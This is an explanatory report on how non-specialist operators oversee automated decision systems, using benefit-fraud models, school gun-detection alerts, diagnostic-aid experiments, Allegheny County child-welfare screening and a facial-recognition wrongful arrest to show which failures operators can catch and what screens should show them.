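# Human oversight of automated decision systems by operators who are not machine-learning specialists

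## What the operator is asked to do and how decision systems go wrong

Human oversight of automated decision systems means having people monitor the systems' outputs and step in when one is wrong. A decision system is software that uses a trained statistical model to score, sort, recommend or decide on individual cases. It may be used to decide which benefit claim needs a second look, which brain scan a radiologist should read first, or whether a student on a camera feed is holding a gun. The organisation that builds or sells the software is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. The operator works with the outputs case by case and has to step in when one is wrong, but has no training in machine learning, did not build the model and cannot inspect it. Operators include caseworkers, nurses, school principals, police officers and office staff.

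Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task. They divide it into monitoring, which is observing the system's behaviour against a benchmark, and intervening, which ranges from correcting one output to halting the whole process. Because oversight is deliberate under this definition, somebody has to assign the job and train people for it, and merely sitting near the screen does not count.

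### From data to action

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a simple system to find urgent messages from people on Universal Credit, a state benefit. Claimants send their case managers about 2 million messages a month through an online journal, and a small share come from people at risk of harm. According to *Urgent Journal Messages*, DWP's public record of the tool, software searches each message for particular words and phrases, multiplies the matches by weights, and calculates a probability that the message is urgent. The weights come from past messages that specialist staff flagged by hand. If the probability passes a chosen threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's dashboard. The case manager reads it and decides what to do, and can also remove the flag or add one that the software missed.

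The system gives each case a score, which is a probability, and flags the case for attention if the score passes a threshold. In this system, a person is responsible for the action that follows. Someone also has to choose the threshold, because the data don't determine it, and that choice sets how many false alarms the staff will tolerate for each real case they catch.

Rotterdam instead set its cutoff by rank. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, obtained the model that the city used to look for welfare fraud. The model turned 315 inputs about each recipient, including age, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, into a risk score between 0 and 1. From 2017 to 2021, officials ranked every recipient and referred the top tenth for investigation. Under this rule, the share of recipients referred stays the same however common fraud is that year.

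### A benefits office with 10,000 claims

A hypothetical benefits office with round figures illustrates the arithmetic. The office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 200 are irregular, meaning that it should not pay them as submitted because they contain either fraud or an honest mistake. A decision system scores every claim and flags those above its threshold. Six caseworkers review the flagged claims, and the office pays the rest without human review.

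| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true problem cases that the system flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it leaves alone, here 8,820 of 9,800, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true problem cases, here only 160 of 1,140, or 14%.

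Most people are surprised at first that only 14% of flags are right when the system catches 80% of irregular claims and clears 90% of sound ones. This happens because sound claims outnumber irregular ones by 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate on sound claims produces far more flags than an 80% success rate on irregular ones. Each caseworker gets 190 flags a month, of which about 27 are right and 163 are wrong. The flags are still useful, since a flagged claim is seven times as likely to be irregular as one drawn at random. Overall accuracy, which often appears in sales material, is almost useless here because the system gets 89.8% of claims right, while a system that never flagged anything would get 98%.

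The system also missed 40 irregular claims, about one in every 220 of the 8,860 it did not flag. Caseworkers will not find these claims however carefully they review the flagged ones, because unflagged claims never reach them.

The invented numbers are plausible. DWP reports a precision of 15.3% in 2024 and a recall (another word for sensitivity) of 79.7% for its urgent-message tool. The true recall may be slightly lower, because the specialist staff whose flags supplied the data looked only at messages with particular key words, so urgent messages without those words could enter the data as non-urgent. DWP's case managers still get to the unflagged messages in the ordinary course of work, a protection that the invented office lacks.

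### Advising, approving, watching

"Human in the loop" covers at least three different jobs.

Some operators make the decision themselves and treat the output as advice. From 2017, police in Durham, England, had a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, but officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation. Officers often went along with the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS concludes from such cases that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding by itself and put safeguards around it accordingly.

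Other operators approve or veto each output. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from the company Omnilert that searches camera footage for objects resembling firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff review detections that pass a set threshold and forward some to school safety personnel, who review them again. The company's staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% called for the police. Operators who approve outputs face a narrower question than those who use them as advice, because a school safety manager only has to decide whether an alert stands, while the officer in Durham had to decide what should happen to a suspect.

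The remaining job is to watch a stream of automatic decisions and act when something looks wrong. The safety driver in an Uber test car was doing this job in March 2018 when the car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on a phone. Some office workers do a slower version of this job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person changes a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where a person studies many cases over days or weeks and then has the model retrained or the process redesigned.

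Real deployments blur these roles. DWP also runs a model that estimates the probability that a request for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee who approves or declines them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee sees no risk score and isn't told that a model made the referral, and the department mixes in control-group requests to guard against bias. The model therefore selects cases for the employee but gives no advice on them. In the invented office, the caseworkers decide on flagged claims with the flag as advice, and nobody has the job of watching the other 8,860.

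### What the operator already knows

Operators also differ in what they know. A nurse knows patients and a caseworker knows claims, and that knowledge is enough for a good deal of checking. A caseworker with a flagged claim can open the payslips, phone the employer, and discover that a suspicious jump in income was three months of back pay. The caseworker doesn't need to know how the model turns inputs into a score, because the evidence comes from outside the model. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that physicians with real expertise in a disease are better placed to notice when a system diagnoses it wrongly.

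Some operators know neither the subject nor the model well. On the evening of October 20, 2025, Omnilert's software raised an alert about a student who had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County while he waited for a ride home after football practice. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police representative had looked at it and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police drew their guns on the student. In November 2026 he and three other teenagers sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers.

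The principal had not noticed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that taking these steps on a phone could lead a user to overlook the cancellation text, and that the district had given no individual training on the system.

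The principal could usefully have checked whether a trained person had already reviewed the alert and what that person had concluded. The picture was harder to judge, because running a school gives nobody practice at spotting a handgun in an enlarged camera still. It also wasn't independent evidence, because it was the same picture that had set off the software. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Such a number helps only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the actual frequency, so that nine in ten alerts scored at 90% show a real gun. Fewer than 1% of the district's alerts needed the police, which gives some reason to doubt the calibration, though most of those alerts may have had lower scores. An operator in this position needs to see the result of any earlier review before anything else on the screen,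 just as a caseworker needs to see the payslips.

### Six ways to fail

Decision systems go wrong in several ways, and they leave different traces.

- A single wrong output: the software took a snacking student at Kenwood for a possible gunman because of his hand movements and the position and shine of what he was holding.
- Errors concentrated in one group: DWP's advances model referred claimants in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, although the referrals were less often correct.
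- Drift, a change over time in the cases or in what the data mean: in the invented office, more claimants take up app-based work, and the uneven weekly income that used to suggest an irregular claim becomes ordinary.
- Broken or missing input: an employer's payroll feed fails overnight, and a thousand claims arrive with an income of zero.
- Use outside the intended purpose: the Basque Country brought a partner-violence risk tool into its courts to aid judges, though its developers had made it for police officers.
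- Changed behaviour after an update: the provider retrains the model, and a caseworker's hard-won sense of which flags to distrust no longer fits.

A single wrong output can also be a missing alert. A student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the gunman's weapon. No court has ruled on the allegation. Operators are poorly placed to catch missing alerts, for the same reason that caseworkers miss the 40 unflagged claims.

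Operators can also miss errors that affect one group more than another, because the pattern appears only when someone counts cases by group. The figures on age come from DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July. It also found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff turned down referred requests from both groups at equivalent rates. IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into this and received assurances that the model does not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor. A disparity can still arise if other claim characteristics are more common in one group. An operator who checks the list of inputs for bias may therefore find nothing objectionable, and each referral may look reasonable on its own.

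DWP judged the overall concern about unfair treatment to be minimal and kept the model running, but it committed to retraining the model and then measuring the disparities again. The second measurement matters because retraining can shift errors to other cases as well as remove them.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a system's output instead of checking the evidence. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, the inattention becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. In experiments, experienced professionals, including radiologists, have shown automation bias.

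Operators can also make the opposite mistake and distrust the system without good reason. An operator overrides the system by replacing its output with a different decision, and the override is wrongful if the output was correct. Operators may override too often because they overestimate their own judgement or, as Sterz and colleagues suggest, because a badly designed job leaves them wanting to feel needed.

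In the invented office, caseworkers could commit either fault without reading a single claim. A caseworker who cleared every flag would be right 86% of the time, but six caseworkers doing this would let through all 160 irregular claims that were flagged. If they upheld every flag instead, they would stop 980 sound claims a month, each from someone waiting for the money. The first habit can be mistaken for independence and the second for diligence, although neither involves checking the claims.

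### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can reduce it. They define an operator as effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The operator needs causal power, meaning that some available action must really change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is any intervention that the workplace ignores. Poland's public employment service came close to this between 2014 and 2019. Its advisers had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

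The operator also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. An operator can lose it through exhaustion, or because the job is so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it. Finally, the operator must have fitting intentions, meaning that they actually want to reduce the risk. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the incomes that welfare recipients had declared, and staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices. EDPS describes targets that put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees passed notices on without proper review.

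Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also determine whether a person is morally responsible for an outcome. An operator who lacked the power, information or self-control to prevent a harm is therefore not responsible for it in this sense, even if the deployer's job description says otherwise.

At Kenwood, the principal met some of the conditions but not all of them. The district sent alerts to principals only "for awareness purposes", so the principal had no formal power over the alert but could still act on it by telephone. Nothing in the published accounts suggests bad intentions or a lack of self-control. The principal lacked one piece of information, and being able to act without it made matters worse than having no power would have.

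The four conditions describe the operator, and Sterz and colleagues say they intentionally left open how much power or information is "sufficient" in a given setting. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. An operator could satisfy all four conditions to a reasonable degree and still miss half the errors. A deployer would find that out only by measuring how many errors operators catch, for instance with seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real cases.

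### The irony of the human monitor

An older objection questions whether operators can do this monitoring at all. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), writing about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether the system is working properly.

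Bainbridge argued that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge, at some higher level, whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person has no clear basis for deciding which results to accept. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task."

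The argument is strong, but it assumes that the machine is better than the people it replaces, which is often untrue. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the irony to say that organisations automate because the machine does the job more reliably *or more cheaply*. A cheaper system may well be worse than the people it replaces, in which case it makes sense for them to check it. Even sincere claims that a system is better can turn out to be wrong. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which staff pick out the ones that an investigator should see. The city stated in its public register of algorithms that the model could judge which applications deserved investigation better than a staff member could. The city then tried the model on live applications and found that it was still neither fair nor effective, as the Pulitzer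 Center recounts.

Bainbridge's operator also had little information beyond the instruments, and the automatic controls took their readings from the same plant. Many operators of decision systems have more to go on. The caseworker who phones an employer does not need to calculate better than the model, because the call brings in a fact that the model never had. Bainbridge's objection is strongest where the operator sees only what the software saw, and a principal looking at an enlarged camera image on a phone is nearly in that position.

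## Deciding who can catch which failure

A deployer that expects operators to catch mistakes must first determine which mistakes they can see. A caseworker who has a claim and a payslip to compare can tell that one output is wrong, but would find it much harder to notice that the system has been getting worse over several months. Researchers in Germany and Denmark put doctors in roughly that position and published the results in November 2026.

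### Doctors with a failing system

For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues had 48 people classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each heard 40 recordings, which they could replay at will, and got a recommendation on each one from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but they had edited its recommendations by hand to control the error rate, which they raised in steps.

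| Block of ten recordings | System's accuracy | System's errors | Accuracy of people using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed problem | above 60%, but below people working unaided |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed problems | above 50%, but below people working unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed problems | 58.3%, below people working unaided |

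In the last block, the researchers added another clue that something had broken by showing on the screen the sound wave of a different recording from the one being played.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and answered again. The other half saw the recommendation before they listened. The first group's initial answers show how well people did without help. The accuracy of those answers did not change significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings did not cause the falling scores. From the second block on, people would have done better with the system switched off.

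Participants averaged 58% in the last block, where accepting every recommendation would have scored zero, so they were not simply obeying the system. That is still a poor result, since tossing a coin would get 50%. They had the opposite problem in the first block, where they must have overruled some correct recommendations, because the system alone was right 90% of the time and people using it managed only 81%.

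In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had expected answering first to protect people by giving them a view of their own before the system could sway them. A loss of confidence may help explain the result. Among those who judged first, confidence in their initial answers fell from block to block although the answers were as good as before, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had read that the system was 96% accurate took each disagreement as a sign that their own ears were failing.

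Few of the 48 participants noticed the decline. After the experiment, six (12.5%) said without being prompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said that something about the system had changed. It had been wrong on 20 of the 40 recordings, including all of the last ten.

Schlicker and colleagues list several limits. More than a third of the participants were still in training, although experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, and the decline was steep and steady, while real faults may be subtler or intermittent. In the last block, the effect of the wrong recommendations can't be separated from that of the mismatched pictures. The participants also had no patient to examine and no vital signs to consult. The researchers think oversight would be harder still in a real clinic, where doctors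 are tired and short of time. That may be so, but real doctors can also examine the patient, which the rest of the evidence suggests matters a great deal.

### Why disagreement is a weak signal

The decline was so hard to notice because listeners had good reason to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. Suppose a listener is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two will disagree on about 26 recordings in 100, and the listener will be wrong on 18 of those 26.

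If the system's accuracy falls to 60%, the listener and the system disagree on 44 recordings in 100, and the system is wrong on 32 of those 44. Self-doubt is now the wrong response, but a single disagreement looks the same as before. Over ten recordings, the expected number of disagreements rises from two or three to four or five. Even at the system's original accuracy, four or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. To notice the change, the listener would have to count disagreements over many more recordings or learn the right answers afterwards. The experiment's procedure did not supply those answers.

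Like many operators, a caseworker who clears a flag seldom hears whether the claim later turned out to be irregular. Someone who collects the outcomes of several hundred claims can use ordinary statistics to tell a real decline in performance from bad luck, but that is a different job from reviewing claims and needs different information.

### Wrong advice on a single case

Even expert operators may miss individual wrong outputs. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had only simulated. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) gives the share of mammograms that the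 radiologists rated correctly in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but Sánchez cautions against using its figures to estimate how often this happens in real clinics. The readings had no consequences for any patient, and a system that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases would be far worse than those in clinical use.

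Experience can also protect people completely, at least on a narrow task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the system, but in only 7 of 30 when the system falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a deployer should find out how its own staff respond to wrong outputs rather than assume that experts will catch them or that nobody will.

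A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without prompts from a system. For cancers the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, although they could see every image both times.

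The readers in all these experiments had little to go on except the image or sound that the system had also used. Under those conditions, the source of the advice may not matter much. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. The problem seems to be that people have no separate way to check the advice.

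### Call screeners in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence that operators can correct a faulty system comes from people who had a separate way to check it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the likelihood that the child will be placed outside the home, or that somebody will report the family again. If the predicted risk of placement is 18 or more, the call screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

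A technical fault, discovered some time after the launch, had been distorting some of the scores. Database queries were returning zeros for information that existed. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the displayed scores and with what the screeners did. They had records of 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

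The screeners overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They sent on 66% of all the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. Reports that should have been marked went to investigation at about the same rate whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

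The later investigations support the screeners' choices. Among families investigated in the same 11-to-15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and only 15% of the others. The screeners were less successful at catching scores that were too high, where a clear difference appeared only at the top of the range.

The screeners paid attention to the tool but also gave weight to other things. Reports with a true placement score of 18 or more went to investigation 58% of the time before the county introduced the tool and 71% of the time afterwards. This increase counts against the possibility that the screeners looked good when the tool was wrong simply because they were ignoring it.

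De-Arteaga and colleagues describe what those other things were:

- The screeners heard the call itself, which the tool did not use.
- They could open the county's records and read the family's history, including the items that the faulty queries had turned into zeros.
- They had made these decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to read the records.

The researchers wonder whether screeners hired after the launch would do as well, since they would never have had to work without a score.

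The screeners did not need to realise that the tool was faulty. A screener who hears an alarming call, reads an alarming history and sees a middling score may decide to give the call and the history more weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that the screeners might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, which implies that the screeners had not discovered it. The screeners corrected many individual decisions, but the fault remained in the tool.

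The study analyzes past events that nobody designed as an experiment, so it cannot separate the effect of the call from the effect of the records or of earlier training. It also uses the corrected score as the standard for what was right, which is still only a prediction. But the screeners were handling real reports about real children, which no laboratory study can reproduce.

Together, the Allegheny study and the medical experiments give a deployer a fairly practical test. Operators can catch a wrong output if they have evidence that the system did not use, or used wrongly, and know how to read it. The caseworkers in the invented benefits office pass this test when they can open the payslips and phone the employer. If the office took away the telephone and showed them only the score and the fields that produced it, they would be much closer to the position of the radiologists reading mammograms.

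### Failures that no single case reveals

Some failures stay hidden even from operators with excellent evidence, because every individual case looks reasonable. Sánchez gives two medical examples.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. A nurse might well learn from experience that most of the alerts were false, but had no way of knowing how many cases the model missed, because a missed case produces no alert.

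The other example is a program that American health organisations used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied its scores for 49,618 patients and found that it used past health care spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill the Black patients were. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse checking one patient's score against that patient's bills would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was the designers' choice of what the model should predict.

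Even operators who are looking for unfairness may not act on it. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

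Whether an operator can see a failure sometimes depends on whether it produces too many flags or too few. In the invented office, the broken payroll feed gives 1,000 claims an income of zero. If a zero makes a flag more likely, the model will flag nearly all of these claims. That is almost 900 extra flags, or about 150 for each caseworker, and the first few payslips will reveal the fault. If a zero makes a flag less likely, the model won't flag the claims and the office will pay them. The fault then goes unnoticed, perhaps for months, because the caseworkers see only slightly fewer flags that week.

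### Three layers of oversight

Operators cannot see every failure, so other people have to watch for the rest. Gaube and colleagues add a third layer, compliance oversight, to real-time oversight of single outputs and systemic oversight of patterns. Compliance oversight enforces the law and the contract. For example, a hospital compliance officer might respond to patients' reports by ordering the provider to retrain a model. Systemic oversight can also change the task, the staffing or the procedures around the model. The framework grew out of a week-long seminar in Germany in the summer of 2025. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises the seminar.

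The layers need to pass information to each other. In the framework's radiology example, a radiologist overrides an output they judge to be a risk to a patient. A clinical safety officer studies the pattern of such errors. A governance committee can then limit the system to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and inform the vendor. If the radiologist's override goes no further than the one report, hospital staff will have to keep correcting the same errors, as staff in Allegheny County did.

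One person can work in more than one layer, which helps small organisations. It is riskier for two people to share a task, because each may assume that the other is doing it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, writing down the roles revealed this risk. A deployer should therefore assign one named person to each kind of failure.

In the invented office, the caseworkers already provide real-time oversight of the flagged claims. A supervisor or analyst could provide systemic oversight by recording how each flagged claim turned out and checking some of the unflagged ones. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives a tenth of decisions as an example of a sampling rate and advises including different types of outcome in the sample. A random tenth of the office's 8,860 unflagged claims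 is 886 claims, of which about four would be irregular. Checking all 886 would take over three-quarters as much work as checking the 1,140 flagged claims. The office might check a smaller sample, but then it would need several months to learn anything about the irregular claims that weren't flagged.

People affected by the decisions can also catch failures. Langer and colleagues include a talk by Motahhare Eslami, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, on how ordinary users discover harms that formal audits miss. Complaints are useful but lopsided, since many claimants will object if the office wrongly stops their money, while nobody is likely to report an overpayment.

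### Whether human review can justify deployment

Some critics ask first whether the system should be in use at all. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight, and concluded that they do more harm than good. He argues that most research shows people are bad at judging which outputs to trust, so requiring human review does little to prevent errors. The requirement still makes people feel safe enough to adopt a bad system, and it lets managers and vendors blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

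Green gives the example of the Detroit police, who arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed the arrest on "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed the people using it. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the leaders who chose the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

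Green therefore argues that if policymakers would trust an algorithm only with a significant number of human overrides, they should improve it, or stop using it if they cannot improve it enough. The EDPS similarly says in its 2026 checklist that a system needing frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production until the deployer has dealt with the risks. Both also think that some systems are wrong however accurate they are. The EDPS would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright, and Green adds that better reviewers would only make an unjust system harder to criticise.

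The rule about frequent intervention should count wrong decisions that take effect unless a person steps in. In the invented office, caseworkers ought to clear 86% of the flags. If a flag only sends a claim to a caseworker for review, clearing it is part of the intended process, and a false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time and perhaps causes a short delay. If a flag stops the payment until somebody releases it, 980 people a month are waiting for money because of an error. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one office and unacceptable in another.

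The Allegheny study gives a reason to keep human review. Review did reduce the damage there, as Green acknowledges, and taking people out would have left the families with the wrong scores. Any system may also develop a fault that nobody foresaw. Green says that removing human oversight is certainly not the answer, and that how far better design could improve oversight is an open question. He argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify it in writing, test whether people can oversee it (first with lay volunteers, then with practitioners), and submit the results for public approval.

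That demand is reasonable, and the heart-sound trial shows what a test could look like. Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to define success: people and system together do better than the system alone, or they do no worse than people alone. Their participants did not outperform the good system when they used it, and they did worse with the bad system than people working alone. A deployer with those results could not honestly list the doctors as a safeguard. Results like Allegheny County's would justify listing the operators, but only as a safeguard against wrong scores on individual reports.

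Green's argument is therefore strongest for failures that operators cannot see. If the deployer has nobody else to watch for such a failure, it should limit what the system can do or not use the system.

### Who should watch for what

The table lists who should watch for each kind of failure, using the benefits office as the example. It adds missed cases to the six kinds already described, because they need someone different to watch for them than other wrong outputs do.

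| Failure | Does one case reveal it? | Signal | Who should watch | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong output on a case the operator sees | Yes, if the operator has evidence that the system lacked or misread | A payslip, phone call or record contradicts the output | The operator | Treat the decision as fully automatic, and use the system only if its error rate is acceptable without review |
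| A missed case | No, if operators see only flagged cases | Problems turn up in a random sample of unflagged cases | A supervisor or analyst who draws the sample | Keep another route by which staff see these cases, or do not make the system the only check |
| Errors concentrated in one group | Rarely | Error rates differ when someone counts them by group | An analyst with data on groups, who reports to the compliance officer | Do not let the outputs affect people until someone can measure the difference |
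| Drift | Rarely | Fewer flags prove right, or the mix of claims changes | An analyst at the deployer, together with the provider | Set an expiry date, and stop using the system unless it passes a new test |
| Broken or missing input | Often, if the operator can open the original record | A recorded income of zero beside a payslip, or a sudden jump or fall in flags | An automatic check on incoming data, then the operator | Have the system refuse cases with missing or implausible data |
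| Use outside the intended purpose | Rarely, because the output looks normal | The actual use differs from the provider's written purpose | The manager who approves each use, and the compliance officer | Stop that use until someone has tested the system for it |
| Changed behaviour after an update | Rarely | The old and new versions give different outputs on the same past cases | The provider, who announces the update, and an analyst who runs the comparison | Keep the old version, or suspend the system until someone can compare them |

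## What to show about each case

A caseworker needs evidence to catch a wrong flag, and access to that evidence depends largely on the screen. Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into three questions, which can also be used to test a screen: is the right information there, will the operator notice it, and will the operator interpret it correctly?

A screen can pass one part of this test and fail another. At Kenwood High School, the alert included the cancellation, but the principal did not notice it. Information can also arrive too late or be spread across several systems. Gaube and colleagues point out that even when operators notice information, they interpret it according to their earlier beliefs and the consequences they expect from a mistake. For example, a caseworker who fears blame for overpayments may read a doubtful payslip differently from one who fears complaints.

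### A "93% match" in Jacksonville Beach

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The following August, police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later. The fullest account is Dillon's own *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit against the city, the sheriff and two officers, so it gives only one side.

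According to Dillon, the investigation started from a poor picture. An officer had photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen with a cell phone, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigator sent pictures to other agencies, and on December 15 a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed back that a facial recognition program had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

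Facial recognition software converts a face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates in a database, and lists the closest ones. The percentage measures how similar two templates are, not the chance that they come from the same person. The software can return a list even when the suspect isn't in the database. One Florida database that the sheriff's office can search held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one image in a million resembled the suspect that closely, a search would find about 38 of them.

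Dillon alleges that the email left out how many other candidates the search returned, how they scored, and how bad the picture was. He also believes it didn't include a reminder that the result was only a lead. The investigator apparently didn't ask about any of this. The one number in the email was easy to misread.

The investigator still had several ways to find the mistake:

- The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, which hardly fits somebody who lives 300 miles away.
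- When the investigator phoned Dillon, he said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that a scar ran from his hairline to his nose. Nobody compared the scar with the footage.
- A search of licence-plate readers covering the day of the incident and the days on either side found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county.
- The man had collected food without ordering at the counter, so Dillon believes he had ordered online or by app. The order might have led to a name, but police never requested the records.

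The plate search proves little by itself, since people can travel in someone else's car. The order records could have been decisive. But the easiest check needed no new records, because the investigator already knew that the suspect was a regular and that Dillon lived in Fort Myers. He needed to compare those two facts and take the contradiction seriously.

Instead, he arranged a photo lineup, and the manager picked out Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Her identification depended on the software's match, although it looked like separate evidence. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man on camera, and police normally choose the other photographs in a lineup to resemble their suspect. Of the six photographs, Dillon's was therefore likely to look most like the man on camera, whether or not he was guilty. By his lawyers' count, police used photo lineups in more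 than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false facial recognition match.

The judge who signed the arrest warrant saw even less than the investigator. According to Dillon, the application cited the 93% match and the lineup but left out the plate search, the phone call, the manager's remark about a regular customer, and the distance to Fort Myers.

### What counts as corroboration

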